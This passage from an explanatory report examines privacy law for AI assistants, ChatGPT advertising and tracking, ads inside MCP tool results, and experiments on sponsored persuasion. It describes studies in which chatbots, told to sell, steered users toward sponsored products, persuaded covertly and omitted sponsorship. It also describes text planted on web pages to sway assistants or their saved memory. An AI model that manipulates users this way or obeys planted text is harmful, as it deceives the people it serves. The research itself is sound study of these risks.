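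Federal law also lets communications companies intercept messages in the ordinary course of their business. In January 2026 an Illinois court used this exception to dismiss a claim against RingCentral, whose AI transcribed calls to dental clinics, because transcription was part of the service it sold. Farley and Saladrigas note that the court distinguished transcription from intercepting messages for targeted advertising. They expect the ruling to lead more plaintiffs to sue under state law.

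### Consent and legitimate interest in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, even companies based elsewhere. It requires a legal ground for each use of personal data. Consent is one ground, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Planet49 (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not produce consent. A toggle that allows training on conversations by default would not produce consent either, for the same reason.

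Providers can avoid that problem by relying on a different legal ground, "legitimate interest", as OpenAI and Meta have done to train models on people's data in Europe. This ground does not require people's agreement, but the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. People also have a right to object, so European users get an opt-out.

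The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, depending on the case. It told regulators to consider whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. In May 2025 a Cologne appeals court refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train AI on adults' public posts. That ruling was urgent and preliminary, and using posts that people chose to publish is easier to justify than using a private conversation about illness.

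Health data has special protection, as does data on matters such as religion, sexuality and political opinions. A company cannot rely on legitimate interest alone to use it and usually needs explicit consent, though there are other exceptions. The Court of Justice reads the category broadly and ruled in 2024 that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine can be health data even without a prescription. A question that begins "my back has hurt for months" would probably qualify too. Ordinary chats will almost inevitably include messages like this, and regulators have not settled how much filtering a provider must do before training on those chats.

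The ePrivacy Directive also requires a company to get consent before it stores information on a user's phone or computer or reads what is there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal, and a company cannot rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. The rule covers most advertising trackers, which read the page in the user's browser. Clicking "accept" on a cookie notice about page views is weak evidence that someone agreed to send Meta a summary of a medical question.

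Oliveira and colleagues found trackers and open chat links, and assessed them against both laws. Individuals can claim compensation under the GDPR. In July 2025 a German court awarded one person €5,000 over Meta's tracking tools, PPC Land reports, though that case did not concern an assistant.

### Decisions against assistants

Italy's data protection authority has acted against AI assistants more often than most such authorities. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for its processing and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had no working check on users' ages, although it said it excluded minors.

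The fine therefore concerned basic duties and did not settle whether a companion app may use intimate conversations for training if it explains this properly. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

In December 2024 the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the decision is an uncertain guide to what the law requires. The authority also blocked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek's makers explained their use of data in a way the authority considered wholly insufficient.

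### One add-on under both systems

Suppose the store page for a free add-on promises to "protect your AI chats" by warning users before they reveal a phone number. The add-on's privacy policy mentions that the company collects prompts and replies for marketing analytics. Two women, one in San Diego and one in Milan, install it, and each asks an assistant about her back pain.

In the San Diego example, the FTC would compare the promise on the store page with what the add-on does. A reasonable person would expect a protective tool to keep her chats private, and the collection would matter to her decision to install it. Judging by the Sears case, the sentence in the policy would probably not be enough disclosure. The FTC could also argue, as it did against Avast, that selling the data was unfair. Under California's privacy act, accepting the policy would not count as consent, but the company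 might not need consent if it gave proper notice and a way to opt out.

The San Diego user could sue under the wiretap statutes because the add-on copied her exact words as she sent them, and the company that made it was not a party to the conversation. The company would answer that she had agreed to the policy. If a court accepted that, it could defeat the federal claim, but under California's statute the company would still have to explain why it did not need the assistant provider's consent.

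In Milan, whether the company needs the user's consent depends first on why the add-on reads the page. Checking a prompt for phone numbers may be strictly necessary for the service she requested, particularly if the check happens on her own computer. Sending the prompt away for marketing is not strictly necessary, so the company needs her consent under the ePrivacy rule. It also needs her explicit consent for the health information. A sentence in a policy doesn't provide either kind of consent. If refusing means losing the add-on, her agreement may not be freely given.

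The company could fix much of its legal problem in the US by stating plainly on the store page that it sells people's chats. In the EU, it would also have to let users refuse. EU law may be weaker on enforcement, since a small company with no European office can be hard to fine.

### Changes that lawmakers have proposed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, subject to the same balancing of interests. It would also allow some health and similar data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to remove it. Websites could measure their own audiences without asking for consent, but this exemption would not cover a tracker that gives chat titles to an advertising company for that company's own use. The European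 Parliament and the member states can change the proposal.

In California, regulations in force since January 2026 require businesses to assess the risks before they start selling or sharing personal information. From January 2027, browsers must also offer a setting that signals to every website a user visits not to sell or share the user's data. But SB 690, a bill the state senate passed in June 2025, would exempt tracking for a "commercial business purpose" from the wiretap statute, which could end many suits like Couture's.

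None of these changes deals with what an assistant says about privacy. Batt points out that the legal consequences are uncertain when a chatbot falsely assures someone that a conversation is confidential. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. American courts have yet to decide whether Meta would be bound in the same way by an assistant's promise that it "won't tell a soul".

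## How paid influence reaches an assistant

A mattress company that wants assistants to favour its products can buy a labelled advertisement beside the answer, or sponsor a chatbot that the user can question. It can pay an operator to add a line to a system prompt, or pay for a place in the results that an assistant fetches from an outside tool. It can also plant text where the assistant will read it, without paying anyone. Users can notice the advertisement most easily and the planted text least easily.

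### Labelled ads in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month according to Fortune (2026). By 11 August it had expanded to five more large markets, including Brazil and Japan, and a week later it announced a European expansion in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers in late August.

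OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, but not as quickly as the company wanted. In May its goal was $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). On 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, far below the pace it needed for 2026. OpenAI therefore has a reason to sell more ads, or more intrusive ones.

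OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, which is a real benefit. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a provider with no competitors and finds that ads can fund a useful service for people who would get nothing if everyone had to subscribe. But subscribers can lose in this model, because when ads make the cheaper plans worse, the provider can charge more for the same ad-free plan. Competition between providers might limit this.

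### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's pitch to advertisers is that people tell ChatGPT what they want, what matters to them and what limits they face. Its ad system uses that information in several steps, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
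2. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break OpenAI's rules or duplicate others, and apply the advertisers' budgets and targeting.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

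Advertisers cannot buy a particular conversation, but they can guide the matching with "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where their product would be relevant.

OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Its guide for advertisers does not give the formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. The highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose two mattress companies compete for the same chat:

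| Company | Highest bid per click | Relevance score | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Company B wins with the lower bid. It pays $2.50 a click, because $2.50 × 0.8 equals A's score of 2.0. Company A would have to bid more than $6 to beat B.

This protects users from some irrelevant ads, but a high relevance score doesn't mean the mattress is good for the customer's back. OpenAI selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes", and by August, in most campaigns, advertisers paid for clicks or aimed at results such as purchases. An ad that frightened people into clicking could therefore do well in the auction unless a filter caught it.

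The role of money has also become clearer since the launch. OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. The company now tells users that it considers both relevance and bids.

### What OpenAI promises about answers and chats

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" them. It also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. It says it puts trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT.

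Some details of the design support the promise about answers. OpenAI runs the ads on separate systems, which receive information about the conversation, but by default ChatGPT has no access to the ad under its reply. A user who wants to discuss the ad has to share it by choosing "Ask ChatGPT".

Outsiders can check where the ads appear more easily than they can check whether the answers are independent. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT kept them below the reply and separate from its text. That supports the promise about placement. Testing the promise of independence would require comparing answers with and without a paying advertiser, and even that might miss slower effects. A company that earns money from clicks benefits if its model learns to steer conversations towards shopping, even if no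 advertiser has influenced any answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this.

OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, but a question about which mattress suits a bad back is about both health and shopping. The company's system has to classify it as one or the other, and the user may not know how it was classified unless an ad appears.

### The pixel on advertisers' websites

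OpenAI's privacy promise covers what advertisers learn from ChatGPT, but OpenAI also receives information from advertisers' websites. Advertisers can install its tracker, called a measurement pixel, on their sites to tell whether an ad led to a sale. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI presented its measurement tools as a way to judge campaigns without giving advertisers conversations or personal details.

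In September 2026 the security researcher Buchodi, in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, showed how the pixel lets OpenAI connect those visits to a ChatGPT account:

1. While someone uses ChatGPT, the website creates a random identifier. OpenAI's server ties it to the account.
2. The browser stores the identifier in a cookie called __obi, which lasts a year.
3. The person later opens the website of a shop that has installed the pixel. The browser sends the cookie to OpenAI, and the pixel sends details of the page.
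4. OpenAI now has the visit and the account identifier together, and can join them.

Buchodi reproduced this on a phone, where 12 commercial websites, including Wayfair, HelloFresh and Coursera, sent OpenAI the same identifier. In a wider collection of traffic, Buchodi found pixels from 936 advertisers. The tracking also worked for people who had not logged in, though OpenAI tied their identifier to the device instead of an account.

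Besides a page's address, the pixel on many sites also collected email addresses and phone numbers, which it hashed before sending, and postcodes, which it sent unhashed. OpenAI excludes some sensitive fields, such as passwords and diagnoses. But page addresses can also be sensitive, and some that reached OpenAI named a medical condition or belonged to a service for people in debt.

The consent setting is the weakest part of OpenAI's position. OpenAI asks users separately about analytics cookies, which help it understand how its services perform, and marketing cookies. It lists __obi under analytics, and every token that Buchodi decoded recorded permission for analytics. Someone who accepts analytics and refuses marketing therefore appears to get a cookie that OpenAI's advertising system uses, which few people would expect from the labels.

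On 14 September, Buchodi asked OpenAI why it classified the cookie this way and whether refusing marketing would stop it. OpenAI's support team said it would pass the observations on for internal review but answered neither question.

Buchodi observed the mechanism only in Chrome on Android, and only about one ChatGPT session in five produced the token that sets the cookie. It does not work on iPhones, because their browsers block cookies of this kind. The evidence shows what data OpenAI receives and could link, but not what it does with that data. OpenAI describes the pixel as a foundation for "measurement and optimization", and optimising ads normally means learning who is likely to buy. Buchodi's findings do not suggest that the shop receives anyone's chats, so OpenAI can keep its promise about conversations and still learn a good deal about what the same people do elsewhere.

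### Sponsored Agents

OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser about the product before deciding whether to visit the company's website. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that the test covers some American advertisers. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat.

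A mattress company's agent is like a salesman in its shop. The customer knows whom he works for and may still find him useful, since he can explain the difference between two mattresses better than a banner ad can. This is ordinary persuasion if the agent's label stays visible and the user can leave easily.

The agent in a sponsored chat talks much like the assistant the user has just left. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that conversational ads imitate the interface people came to use, and could blur paid and unpaid content more effectively than Google's or Meta's ads. A user who has learned to trust ChatGPT's advice may extend some of that trust to the agent, even after reading the label.

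Messaging an advertiser through an ad also affects privacy. OpenAI tells users that the advertiser will see the messages they send it, but nothing else. Someone who has already described her back pain to ChatGPT may describe it again to the mattress company without thinking that she is sharing it with someone new. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, written before the announcement, predicted that such agents would collect sales leads, the details of people a company could contact later.

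*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that advertisers are unlikely to be content with a clearly labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in personal conversation. Sponsored Agents let advertisers converse with users without changing ChatGPT's ordinary answers, at least for now.

### Other providers

According to Fortune, Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. In October it still told users that it did not use Gemini chats to show them ads. Ji and colleagues note that Microsoft sells ad formats designed for Copilot. Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose the ads people see in its other apps. Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude.

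Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI planned to let them pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok. Paid content would then appear much closer to the answer than it does in OpenAI's separate box. Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, but its executives said in February 2026 that it was phasing out ads because they could make users doubt its answers.

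### A line in the system prompt

Users see no label on the screen when an operator's instruction shapes an answer. This hardly matters when a mattress shop's own bot recommends the shop's mattresses, because customers expect it, but it does matter when the operator seems independent. For example, a website that offers advice on back pain could take a commission from one manufacturer and tell the model to mention that manufacturer's mattresses first, or to leave out a cheaper rival. This is sponsored steering, which means wording, ordering or omitting parts of an answer to favour a party that pays.

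Users can't compare the answer they receive with one that nobody paid to influence. They could ask the bot whether anyone pays for its recommendations, but the system prompt that steers those recommendations can also contain instructions for answering that question.

Companies write hidden instructions that serve their own interests. WhatsApp, for example, told its support chatbot not to recommend a regulator, though nobody paid for that instruction. Models can also follow instructions to favour a sponsor and conceal the arrangement, according to research that Pouryousef and colleagues cite. Those experiments used ads that the researchers had invented, so they show that the method can work but not how many real services use it.

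### Ads inside a tool's results

An assistant may call an outside tool to search a shop's stock or compare prices. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an assistant to send a request to a server and receive a result. The assistant's software adds that result to the text the model works from. The tool's owner decides what the result contains and can list a sponsored mattress first.

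A web page shows the reader the word "Sponsored" beside an ad, but when a tool returns the ad to an assistant, the label is just part of the text the model reads. The model may recommend the advertised product and leave out the label, even if neither the model's provider nor the tool's owner intended this.

Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often it could happen. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 MCP server addresses, and 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. The team sent harmless test queries to tools that only look things up, and read the code of 122,656 MCP packages, which people install on their own computers. Language models then checked the suspected ads against the same definitions.

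Researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 servers (0.57%) and in 52 packages (0.04%). Tools on 226 of the servers returned ads in response to the queries. The other servers described sponsored or affiliate content but returned none during the test.

Advertising in these tools is therefore rare so far, but the percentages count servers rather than users. One popular shopping tool could reach more people than hundreds of abandoned ones. The figures are also a minimum, because the team could not test another 159,724 servers that required a login.

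The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that already target agents, but the descriptions of only ten servers mentioned one. The tool's owner had inserted the ads directly on about half of the 226 servers, and the researchers could not tell who had inserted them on most of the others.

Most of the ads the researchers could classify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's owner a commission if the user buys. They counted 2,954 of these on 97 servers, compared with 197 sponsored items on nine. An affiliate link may be attached to a result that would have appeared anyway, whereas a sponsored item can change which products the assistant sees and in what order. But an owner who earns commission on some products still has a reason to list those first.

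The results contained little information that would let a model, or a user, recognise an ad:

| Information supplied with the ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| A statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from the ordinary results | 6.5% |
| The reason for showing it | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

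Nearly two thirds of the links also hid their destination, usually by passing through an address that belonged to the tool's owner.

The ads changed with the query much more than the labels did. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the purpose of the request, usually by asking to buy. Each tool's level of disclosure stayed the same. A user who was ready to spend money could therefore get different paid links from one who was only curious, with no clearer warning.

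### Text planted for the assistant to read

A company can also try to influence an assistant without paying its provider, an operator or a tool's owner. Assistants read web pages to answer questions, and a company can put text on a page to sway the model rather than inform human readers. Models do not reliably distinguish information they should weigh from instructions they should ignore. If the attempt works, the user sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation.

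Making a page easy for an assistant to read is legitimate. A manufacturer that clearly lists its mattress's firmness and price helps everyone. Praise or instructions hidden from human visitors are different, because they work only if the user does not know about them.

Planted text can have a lasting effect if it gets into the notes an assistant keeps about a user, because the assistant may later treat a company's claim as the user's own preference. The page it came from may be long gone, and the user would have to read through the saved notes to find the claim. The provider earns nothing from such planting and may be as much a victim as the user. But it decides what the assistant can save and from which sources, so it can require the user's approval before saving anything.

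### When an agent does the buying

Someone who asks an assistant for advice on mattresses can still look at several before paying. If she instead asks an agent to order one for under $800, it may search three shops, reject a dozen models and buy one. She sees a delivery date and a charge on her card, but she may never see the list the agent chose from, the order of the results or any "Sponsored" labels.

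A modest bias is hard to detect from the purchase alone. The mattress may be good and within her budget, so she has no reason to complain, even if an equally good one cost $90 less. People who choose for themselves at least have a chance of noticing the cheaper option. In experiments cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording all changed which products agents picked, so using an agent does not remove the effects of advertising.

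The usual defences against ads and tracking also work less well. When an agent follows an ad link, it lacks the protections that browsers offer against tracking through redirects. EasyList, a widely used list for blocking web ads, matched only 4.5% of the ad links in the MCP study, because many started at the tool owner's own address or at a normal shop. Blocking those addresses would also block the tool or the shop.

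Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every ad in a tool's result should carry separate fields for the sponsored label, the advertiser, the reason for showing it, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The assistant's app could then show these fields to the user regardless of what the model wrote. This would help only if tool owners filled in the fields honestly, and many now leave out even a simple label. Apps could catch some false declarations by looking for affiliate codes in the links, but this would miss payments that leave no trace in a link.

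## What happens when an assistant is told to sell

An operator can add a line to a system prompt telling the assistant to favour one mattress, but this matters only if the model follows the instruction and customers then choose differently. Researchers tested both in 2026 and found that many models will favour a sponsor after only a mild request, and that a chatbot told to sell can change what many of its users choose.

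### An experiment with e-book readers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book. The software randomly chose a fifth of the titles to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

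The researchers compared five ways of promoting these books:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search engine put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first in each set of five, but described all five neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same instructions, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
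- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot user talked to one of five models, assigned at random: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Qwen3 235b.

| Method | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
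| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and persuasion roughly tripled that rate. The five models did not differ significantly under any of the methods.

The researchers scored detection by asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said no scored zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Under persuasion, the few who noticed something were right about 80% of the books they named, so the average score was low mainly because most people noticed nothing.

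The score may understate what the labelled group knew. Six in ten of them reported no bias, although they had read a warning and seen the labels. Some may not have thought of an openly promoted book as "bias".

### Why position did little and words did a lot

Putting a sponsored book first had little effect in either the search engine or the chatbot, and the small difference between the two could be chance. Readers could see several books at once, none was described more favorably than the others, and people usually know what they like to read. Position might matter more for a product buyers know little about, such as a mattress.

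Sponsored placement can also matter more when an AI agent does the shopping. In tests reported in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time without sponsored placements and 63.3% of the time with them. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from none in 60 attempts to 48. The slots were labelled, so the model had the information it needed to discount them.

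Salvi and colleagues used three language models to look for 11 sales tactics in the conversations from the book experiment, and counted a tactic only if all three found it. When the chatbots were told to persuade, they were 96 percentage points more likely to praise sponsored books than other books beyond what the catalogue justified, and 65 points more likely to tie sponsored books to the reader's own tastes. They rarely made demonstrably false claims.

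They also talked down books without a sponsor, which got caveats and warnings 55 points more often and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. That makes sense, because shoppers expect enthusiasm from a seller, while a dull summary of a rival book looks like neutral information. But the chatbots chose their tactics as each conversation developed, so the association does not prove that the tactics caused the choices.

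Chatbots instructed to hide their purpose largely stopped writing dull descriptions of the other books and used fewer warnings and personal appeals. They persuaded fewer people, but nearly twice as many users still chose a sponsored book as with the search engine. Users reported bias about as rarely as when the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade them, so a company worried about complaints might prefer this approach.

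### Why the label did not protect people

The warning and label together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.47). Labels may still have an effect, since the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, and the researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people who had been warned still chose a sponsored book.

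The label also barely changed the chatbot's behaviour. It still talked down other books and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers who see a "Sponsored" label can tell that money is involved, but not that the chatbot is describing the competing books unfairly.

A political experiment suggests that a fuller disclosure would work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They measured how far each person's support for it moved on a 100-point scale:

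| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, and roughly halved the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test which part of the notice mattered, and they note that such a notice depends on the company describing its instructions honestly. People may also respond differently when shopping.

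Other evidence suggests that labels often fail to change behaviour. Ji and colleagues cite research in which users failed to recognise sponsored recommendations in chatbot answers despite a disclosure. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who used a flattering chatbot. Banners above the chat changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

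A more useful notice on a back-pain site paid by a mattress maker might be "We told this assistant to recommend Brand X," though few companies would volunteer that.

### What the one-dollar choice measured

After choosing, participants in the book experiment could keep the book or take a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the five methods. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion created real conviction, because people would otherwise have given up the books more readily.

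This reading is too generous. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, so most did not care much about the one they had picked. The comparison was also imprecise. Persuasion could have lowered the share who kept their book by almost five percentage points or raised it by almost 14. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) more cautiously reports that this one measure did not decline significantly.

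The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were probably no worse than the others. A real sponsor, however, may be paying because its product is more expensive or worse. The chatbot redirected people's choices without their knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence of harm to their autonomy than to their welfare.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points after chat placement, and hardly at all after search. The labelled group changed their minds as often as the other two persuasion groups, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label.

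The researchers discovered only after collecting the data that they could not deliver the e-books, so this did not affect anyone's choice. They paid participants the price in cash instead.

Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, and each person shopped only once. People might resist the assistant's persuasion more when spending $800 of their own money, or become more trusting after months with the same assistant.

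### Which models favour the sponsor

The chatbots in the book experiment had firm instructions to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a milder request. In an experiment with no real customers, they set up 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website and gave them a list of sponsoring airlines. One version of the system prompt read "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners".

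A simulated customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two. The flights had similar schedules, but the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting had 100 trials. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In another test, the customer asked by name for the cheaper flight. Many models brought up the sponsored one anyway, and the researchers checked what information those models left out.

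| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship | Suggested a sponsoring payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 0–49% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0–9% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings. The paper is inconsistent about how often Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the unrequested flight, giving 28–50% in the text and 56–90% in a table.

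No model did well on everything. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive, sponsored flight and almost never described it more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it hardly ever mentioned the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship more often than the others, but it brought up the sponsored flight every time and nearly always made it sound better. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a check for factual accuracy would have missed both the steering and the missing disclosures.

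"Concealment" may be too strong a word for some of these omissions. Nobody had told the models to disclose the sponsorship, and a website could show a label beside the chat. But without that label, a customer has no way to find out.

It is also debatable whether a model should ignore its operator here. A booking site may promote its partners, as shops do, and a customer who sees both prices can turn the offer down. The promotion becomes exploitative when the customer has asked for advice, sees only the expensive flight and does not know that the airline pays the site.

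Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The two models often resisted the mild request in the flight test, but when firmly instructed to sell books, they did not differ significantly from the other models. Good default behaviour may therefore offer little protection from an operator who writes a more forceful prompt.

Neither study found such a prompt in a real product, and there is no evidence that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any other named provider gives its assistant instructions like these. OpenAI promises that ads in ChatGPT won't influence its answers.

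### Richer customers get the expensive flight

Wu and colleagues also gave the models information about each customer, such as whether she was a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. Letting models reason before answering tended to widen the gap.

To separate the customer's interests from the company's, the researchers gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the site's commission. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

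log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α is the model's baseline leaning towards the sponsor, β measures how much it responds to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and γ measures how much it responds to the commission. An extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ only 0.01 (after both were put on a comparable scale), so its recommendations depended on the customer's wealth and hardly at all on the company's commission. Most models responded to wealth, but fewer responded consistently to commission.

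Models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when they could afford neither. The lower rate may not reflect consideration for poorer customers, because some models reasoned that a person who could not afford the expensive flight would not buy it.

An assistant told to sell may recommend expensive options even when users clearly ask for a low price. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, and seldom mentioned that a cheaper flight existed. When users gave a maximum price in dollars, the gap nearly closed for most of the more capable models.

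### Repeating the flight experiment

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the flight study with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each experiment had 100 trials per model, fewer than in the original study.

Their first attempt went wrong in three ways, because the original paper did not describe every detail of the software:

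- **The judge ran out of space.** A language model classified each answer, but its limit of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) was too short. It used them all on reasoning and returned no verdict. The sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7% of the time, when the researchers had expected about 65%.
- **Answers went missing.** Some models put their reply in a different field from the one the software read, so it saved a blank.
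- **The judge read the wrong text.** It saw the model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt, and concluded that the model had told the customer. Concealment appeared to be 3%, against about 96% in the original results.

These mistakes were in the replication, not the original study, and the team corrected them. But they show how easily someone could publish a reassuring result by accident.

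After the corrections, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53.0%. Only three of the 12 models recommended it more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original. The finding that most models usually recommend the sponsored option therefore did not hold for this group, although a strong tendency to favour that option did.

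The effect of wealth was more consistent. All ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight more often to well-off customers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendation rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with at most seven for raising the commission from 1% to 20%.

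Maier and colleagues emphasise that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, almost matches the original 0.86. This is probably a coincidence. The original figures appear to be probabilities, since a model that never recommended the sponsored flight has an α of zero. The new figure is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

The measured rates also depended on the judge. On the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models, one judge counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and a third 71%. Judges disagreed even more about whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship. The exact concealment rates in both studies are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that models often omit the sponsorship.

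### Payday loans

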